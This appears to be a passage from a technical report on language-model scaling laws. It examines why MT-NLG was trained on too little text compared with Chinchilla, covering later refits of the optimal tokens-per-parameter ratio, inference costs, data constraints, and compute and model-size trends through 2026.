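Porian and colleagues, and Pearce and Song, attribute much of the disagreement between Kaplan's rule and DeepMind's to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and compute in small models. Language models store a list of numbers for each token in their vocabulary, and Kaplan's team left these parameters out. They make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones. They account for about 16 million of the 44 million parameters in DeepMind's smallest listed model, but only 1% of those in its largest and roughly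 0.2% of those in MT-NLG.

Leaving them out makes small models look much smaller than they are and barely affects large ones. As compute increases, the best model size therefore seems to grow faster than it really does. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced a similar distortion by subtracting the same number from the parameter count of every DeepMind model and refitting the formula. The recommended tokens per parameter then fell as compute increased, as they do under Kaplan's rule.

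The other causes that Porian and colleagues found, the long warm-up and the untuned training settings, are also problems of small-scale experiments. None of them is a reason to think a 530-billion-parameter model needs less text.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) reports that Porian and colleagues fitted their laws to only 16 training runs and estimated some losses by interpolating between saved versions of a model. Of the 51 scaling papers it surveys, only 13 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters, so most studied models hundreds of times smaller than MT-NLG. Only 19 of the 51 came with analysis code.

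### Re-estimating the best ratio

Later refits have changed the estimate of 20 tokens per parameter, but the changes are small compared with MT-NLG's distance from it. The table shows the best model size for MT-NLG's compute under several estimates. These sizes and the ratio in the first row are calculated.

| Estimate | Tokens per parameter | Best size |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues, main fit | 18 | 89 billion |
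| Besiroglu and colleagues, with the five outliers | 26 | 75 billion |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 20 | 85 billion |
| Liu and Gore, DeepMind's runs | 36 | 63 billion |
| Liu and Gore, Farseer runs | 21 | 82 billion |
| MT-NLG as trained | 0.5 | 530 billion |

Schaeffer and colleagues compared three ways of counting the models' parameters. The results differ by up to 15.2%, because the counts listed in the Chinchilla paper don't match those implied by the models' dimensions. If every count were wrong by the same factor, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters would shift by roughly that factor, so the counts would have to be off by a factor of 40 for the best ratio to be 0.5.

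The highest figure, 36.4 ± 2.1 tokens per parameter, comes from *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026). Liu and Gore argue that all current language models share the same exponents and differ only in the constants. Their theory predicts that the data term shrinks as D^(−1/3), and that the size term has two parts, one inversely proportional to the width of the model's layers and the other to the number of layers. They got the figure by fitting this formula to 235 of DeepMind's runs.

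That narrow interval understates the uncertainty. Liu and Gore also fitted a simpler version with a single size term to the same runs, and its constants imply about 24. They got 21.3 on Farseer, another team's collection of 404 runs. If 36 is right, MT-NLG's shortage of training text was even greater than DeepMind thought. Given the two models' widths and depths, the formula predicts a loss for MT-NLG 0.034 higher than Chinchilla's, between the 0.021 from Besiroglu's constants and the 0.054 from DeepMind's.

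Czech and colleagues looked for errors in DeepMind's equal-compute method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget. They found that asymmetry in the loss curves shifts the estimated optimum slightly, and that choosing model sizes that aren't centered on the optimum can shift it more. On the runs Meta used to plan Llama 3, the method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the loss formula did. They estimate that using the higher count would waste about $1.4 million, or 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

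They measure waste as the compute a developer could have saved while reaching the same loss with the best split between model size and training text. By that measure, with Besiroglu's constants, MT-NLG wasted about two thirds of its compute budget. A 60% error in the recommended amount of text matters to a company planning a frontier model, but it is much smaller than the shortfall for MT-NLG, which had only about a sixth of the recommended text.

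The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is less certain at larger scales. For budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Even if 4 were right for MT-NLG's much smaller budget, the best model would have had about 190 billion parameters.

### Doubts about the formula

Two papers from the second half of 2026 raise more basic problems. DeepMind's formula adds a size term to a data term, which implies that an extra billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount however much text the model sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on the Farseer runs and found that it was false. Increasing parameters and text together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

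L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is DeepMind's formula. They found k between 0.31 and 0.45 on the Farseer runs and on their own grid of 134 runs. The new formula predicted losses better, especially for models trained on very little or very much text for their size. For example, the average error in predicting longer Farseer runs from shorter ones fell from 1.98% to 0.88%. On DeepMind's original runs k was closer to 1, about 0.77, and the two formulas were about equally accurate.

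The change of formula can greatly affect planning. When extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 FLOP on the Farseer data, the additive formula recommends about 380 tokens per parameter, while the new one recommends 20 to 40. On the team's own grid, the recommended ratio rises with compute instead of falling. The 20 to 1 ratio is therefore not universal, and a developer with different text or training settings may need a different one.

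MT-NLG still has a higher predicted loss than Chinchilla, though. Since k is positive, the model with the smaller sum inside the brackets always has the lower predicted loss, and that model is Chinchilla with the constants from either of the two main grids. The interaction also counts against MT-NLG's design, because it makes extra parameters less useful when the amount of text doesn't grow with them.

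In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) kept DeepMind's additive formula and tested how firmly the data determine its constants. They ran the standard fitting procedure on four sets of runs, including DeepMind's, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When these fits were extrapolated to 300 times the largest training budget, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

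Three hundred times the largest compute budget in DeepMind's data is 9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly what MT-NLG used. The predicted losses for MT-NLG are therefore much less certain than their three decimal places imply. But Mlodozeniec and Frei kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter and measured how far the loss would fall, not which ratio was best. DeepMind's evidence from Gopher and Chinchilla also requires far less extrapolation, because both models were actually trained, each with roughly 60 to 70% of MT-NLG's compute. The conclusion that MT-NLG was trained on far too little text is more certain than any estimate of how much this raised its loss.

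### The cost of running the model

The most important practical objection to DeepMind's rule is that it minimizes the computation needed to train a model and ignores the computation needed to use it. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues made this point in *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Training takes about 6ND operations, and generating T tokens afterwards takes about 2NT more. If many people will use a model, making it smaller than the rule recommends and training it for longer reduces the total computation.

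By Besiroglu's formula, a model with 25 billion parameters would need about 2.5 trillion tokens to match MT-NLG's predicted loss. That is 100 tokens per parameter, five times DeepMind's ratio, yet training would take only 43% of MT-NLG's compute. Generating each token would take about a twentieth as much compute as it does with MT-NLG.

Developers have gone much further than this. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter. Czech and colleagues wrote in 2026 that developers usually overtrain small and medium-sized models on purpose, while the largest models are still often close to compute-optimal. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 39 tokens per parameter.

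The objection is right, so few developers should follow the 20-to-1 rule exactly. But it is a reason to train smaller models on more text, which makes MT-NLG's allocation look worse.

### Running short of text

A better defense of MT-NLG is that its developers didn't have enough text to do otherwise. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) use MT-NLG as an example of this problem in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They note that under DeepMind's rule, a model of its size needs about 30 terabytes of text, more than 30 times what Microsoft and NVIDIA had collected.

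They then tested what happens when developers repeat the text they have. They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens, and varied the number of passes through the data. Up to four passes, repeated text was almost as good as new text. After that its value declined, and eventually further training brought nothing. In their formula, U distinct tokens repeated R extra times are worth

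U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

new tokens.

For MT-NLG's compute, DeepMind's first method gives a model of 82 billion parameters trained on 1.75 trillion tokens, which would take 5.2 passes through the 339-billion-token corpus. By the formula, with U = 339 billion and R = 4.2, those passes are worth about 1.6 trillion new tokens, a loss of only 10%. Microsoft and NVIDIA could therefore have trained a model close to this one on the text they already had.

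The calculation is a little generous because it assumes that all 339 billion tokens were equally worth using, although the team rated some sources lower and sampled them lightly. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that extra parameters lose value when a model is large for its supply of distinct text. This would reduce the 82-billion-parameter model's advantage somewhat, but the penalty is much heavier for a 530-billion-parameter model.

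## What trend data and forecasts recorded

Microsoft and NVIDIA didn't publish MT-NLG's training compute, but in October 2021 a reader of an online AI forum estimated it from the speeds in the announcement. On 280 servers of eight GPUs, with each GPU doing 126 trillion operations per second, a batch that takes 60.1 seconds needs 1.70 × 10^19 FLOP. The reader multiplied this by 68,919, the number of batches in 271 billion tokens, and got a total of 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP.

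The 6ND rule gives only 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the 270 billion tokens that Smith and colleagues reported. Most of the difference arises because the GPUs recomputed intermediate results to save memory, which added another 2ND operations and brought the total to 8ND, or 1.14 × 10^24 FLOP. The 6ND rule also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another, and this accounts for most of the last 2%.

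The reader also compared the estimate with OpenAI's figure for GPT-3 and found that compute had risen by a factor of 3.7, slightly more than parameters. But the estimate includes recomputation, unlike OpenAI's figure. When compute is counted the same way for both models, the increase is a factor of 2.7, slightly less than for parameters.

The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of notable AI models, lists MT-NLG at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Its table of training clusters gives no source for the number, but the number matches the 6ND rule. In *Estimation*, a guide to the database, the group explains that it prefers to count operations because hardware estimates usually require a guess about how much of the chips' peak speed a developer achieved. For MT-NLG, Smith and colleagues had measured the speed. The hardware estimate is still higher because it includes recomputation, which is extra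 work that doesn't train the model any further, so the 6ND figure is better for comparing models.

### Signs of a slowdown in 2021

Other readers of the forum noticed that growth in model size was slowing. GPT-3 had been ten times larger than earlier dense models, while MT-NLG came more than 16 months later and was only three times larger than GPT-3, a doubling about every ten months. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a 2021 study of 139 systems, had estimated that language models had been doubling in size every four to eight months since 2016–2018. Some readers replied that GPT-3 was the outlier, or that the pandemic had delayed its successors. One reader expected fairly slow progress from then on, partly because of the slower growth in model size.

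Someone also asked whether the training corpus was too small. Another reader answered that corpus size was "unimportant", because compute limits how many tokens a developer can train on, and Microsoft and NVIDIA already had more text than they had the compute to use. This was true for a 530-billion-parameter model, but the team had enough compute for so few tokens only because it had chosen such a large model. The reader was assuming Kaplan's rule.

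The first large study of training compute came out a month before the Chinchilla paper. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. They mostly chose systems with over 1,000 citations, historical importance, record results or wide use, but relied on their own judgment for those from 2020 onward. They took each system's compute from its paper or estimated it, then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute over time. They expected most estimates to be accurate within a factor of two.

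Training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. An earlier OpenAI analysis of only 15 systems had found a doubling time of 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues found that growth was slower among the largest models since late 2015, with compute doubling about every ten months (95% interval: 8 to 17). MT-NLG fits this slower trend, since it used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3, equivalent to doubling about every 11 months.

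The slower trend was weak evidence of a slowdown. It came from 16 models that Sevilla and colleagues picked out by eye before setting a threshold that selected them. They suggested that the chip shortage, limited budgets or the difficulty of running huge clusters might explain the trend, but warned that it might be noise.

### The missing middle sizes

In July 2022 the same group published *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which studied the parameter counts of 238 systems. Before 2018 model size had doubled about every 39 months. From 2018 to 2022 it doubled about every four months if all the systems belong to one trend, with language models growing fastest. But the jump in size was followed by a plateau, as the 27 systems above 70 billion parameters, which included MT-NLG and were nearly all released after GPT-3, showed no growth.

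Villalobos and colleagues also found very few models between 20 and 70 billion parameters. They simulated 10,000 data sets with steady growth and random variation, and estimated the chance of such a wide gap at about 1 in 100,000. For language models alone it was about 1 in 50, which is much less striking. They favored two explanations:

- **Engineering costs.** A developer can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters on a single server. A larger one has to be split across servers, which takes a lot of engineering work whether the model has 30 billion parameters or 300 billion. Once a team has paid this cost, it has little reason to stop just above the threshold.
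- **Competition with GPT-3.** After GPT-3's tenfold jump in size, developers who wanted to beat it built something at least as large, while those with other aims, such as models for Arabic or Japanese, stayed small.

Neither explanation is fully convincing. The practitioners whom Villalobos and colleagues contacted didn't mention the server threshold as a major factor in their decisions about scale. And if a sudden jump in size always left a gap, one should have appeared after Word2vec, an earlier language system that was also about ten times larger than its predecessors. Villalobos and colleagues thought the evidence better supported competition, since most models above the gap had set records in generating text.

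Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, is at the upper edge of the gap, and its size suggests a third cause. Kaplan's rule probably contributed to the gap by leading developers to choose models too large for their compute budgets. By the 20-to-1 rule, models with 20 to 70 billion parameters are the best choice for budgets of roughly 5 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The budgets for GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher were all in this range, and the best sizes for them were about 51, 52 and 65 billion parameters. For GPT-3's compute, Kaplan's rule gave about 310 billion.

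Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years. Meta's largest LLaMA model, released in 2023 with 65 billion parameters, fell within that gap.

### Forecasts of MMLU scores

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest that included predicting AI scores on the MMLU exam questions. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, passing the June 2023 forecast 15 months early.

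Better allocation of compute explains only part of the surprise. Gopher had already beaten the June 2022 forecast in December 2021, scoring 60.0% even though it had far too many parameters for its training text. The forecasters had therefore underestimated progress even under the old approach. The slowdown in model size was also a poor guide to progress, since scores rose quickly in the same months that the largest dense models stopped growing.

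### How forecasters revised their views

Chinchilla made forecasters reconsider the trends they were extrapolating. *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022) compared the growth of 45 language models from 2018 to 2022 with the growth each scaling rule would have recommended for the same increase in compute. The table converts Nardo's fitted rates into yearly growth factors.

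| | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Actual growth | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Kaplan's rule | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepMind's fitted formula | 2.4 | 2.8 |

On average, developers had followed neither rule. But the average includes many small models, so it understates how strongly developers of the largest models favored parameters over text.

Nardo saw reasons for both shorter and longer timelines to advanced AI. Developers could improve their models immediately by moving compute from parameters to text, but they would then run out of text sooner. Nardo was most confident about the second argument, and illustrated it with a supply of 3.2 trillion tokens. Developers following DeepMind's formula would use that up by December 2023, instead of May 2025 on the existing trend. The real supply turned out to be much larger, since Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

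Nardo also estimated that Google had wasted $9 million of the $12 million it spent training PaLM. DeepMind's published loss formula implies a similar share, about 72%. Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the formula's constants, which lowers the implied waste to about 42%, or $5 million.

The most disputed argument concerned algorithms. Nardo reasoned that because language models need far more text than people do, there must be a lot of room to make them learn from less. Nardo compared them to a runner who runs a good time with untied shoelaces and will probably run faster once they are tied. One commenter objected that nobody knew how to make models learn efficiently from text, whereas everyone knows how to tie shoelaces. Another pointed out that finding one large improvement leaves one fewer to find. A third thought the main lesson was to trust scaling laws less, and a fourth expected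 developers to get around the shortage of text by having models generate more.

DeepMind showed how to use a fixed amount of compute more effectively, but not how to get more out of each token. Developers could apply the first improvement immediately, while the second depended on research that might take years.

### Parameters and compute as yardsticks

MT-NLG had 7.6 times as many parameters as Chinchilla and 46% more training compute, yet did worse on four of the five tests that allow a fair comparison. Neither parameter count nor training compute is an accurate measure of capability by itself, but parameter count is much less accurate.

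A fairer measure is the compute that a well-allocated run would need to reach the same predicted loss. The last column of the table gives this figure, calculated with Besiroglu's constants.

| Model | Parameters | Compute, 6ND (FLOP) | Compute needed with the best split (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
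| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

Chinchilla has the fewest parameters of the models compared, but only PaLM clearly outperformed it. Ranking the models by raw compute puts only one pair in the wrong order, MT-NLG and Chinchilla. Ranking them by the adjusted figure corrects this, with Chinchilla at twice MT-NLG's level. The adjusted figure doesn't account for differences in text quality and training technique, so it can't explain why Gopher did so much better than MT-NLG on reading questions.

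*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that DeepMind's scaling law cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four for frontier models. MT-NLG's threefold saving is in the middle of that range. The same analysis found that better algorithms halved the compute needed about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so the scaling law was worth roughly 8 to 16 months of average progress.

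The saving also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose value grows with compute. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, which all the models in the table use. The other was the move from Kaplan's split to DeepMind's. Kaplan's rule gives fewer tokens per parameter as compute grows, so its recommendations get worse.

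Compute is therefore a better yardstick for models a decade apart than for two rivals with similar budgets, where a threefold difference in efficiency is enough to reverse their order. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that physical compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023, while algorithms improved by the equivalent of about 22,000 times more compute.

### Compute and model size since 2022

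The slower growth that Sevilla and colleagues saw among the largest models didn't last. If compute had doubled every ten months from MT-NLG onward, the largest runs would have reached about 9 × 10^24 FLOP by July 2024. Meta released its largest Llama 3 model that month, and Epoch AI lists its compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, four times as much. It puts Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost 600 times MT-NLG's compute.

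Training compute estimates for some closed models are much rougher than the one for MT-NLG. Epoch AI bases its GPT-4 estimate on secondhand reports, and gives such estimates a 90% interval of a factor of 31 in either direction. The overall growth rate is clearer. A note on Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) gives a later estimate that training compute for frontier models grows by a factor of four to five per year, doubling every five to six months.

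Parameter counts grew much less than training compute. The largest Llama 3 model is dense, like MT-NLG, but has about a quarter fewer parameters, at 405 billion. Meta trained it with 44 times as much compute and nearly 60 times as much text. All the extra compute went into training on more text, whereas the increase from GPT-3 to MT-NLG had gone entirely into adding parameters.

Very large parameter counts have since come back, mostly in mixture-of-experts models. The layers of these models contain many separate groups of parameters, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from 2026, has 550 billion parameters, slightly more than MT-NLG, but uses only 55 billion on each token. Training it on MT-NLG's 270 billion tokens would take about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of what MT-NLG needed.

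The total therefore can't be compared with MT-NLG's dense count as a measure of computation. Epoch AI counts only the active experts when estimating training compute. The total still matters for memory, because the hardware has to hold every expert. The active count isn't fully comparable with a dense count either, since different tokens use different experts and the model can store more than a dense model with 55 billion parameters.

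In August 2026 The Information reported that NVIDIA was developing a model with one trillion parameters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). The Information cited people working on the project. The model would belong to a new family, separate from the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 that NVIDIA released in 2024.

No Nemotron 4 model had shipped by early December 2026. On December 1 NVIDIA announced that the first, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027. It probably isn't the trillion-parameter model, because NVIDIA used "Super" for the middle size of the Nemotron 3 family and "Ultra" for the largest. If the trillion-parameter model activates a tenth of its parameters, as Nemotron 3 Ultra does, it will use about 100 billion on each token, less than a fifth as many as MT-NLG.
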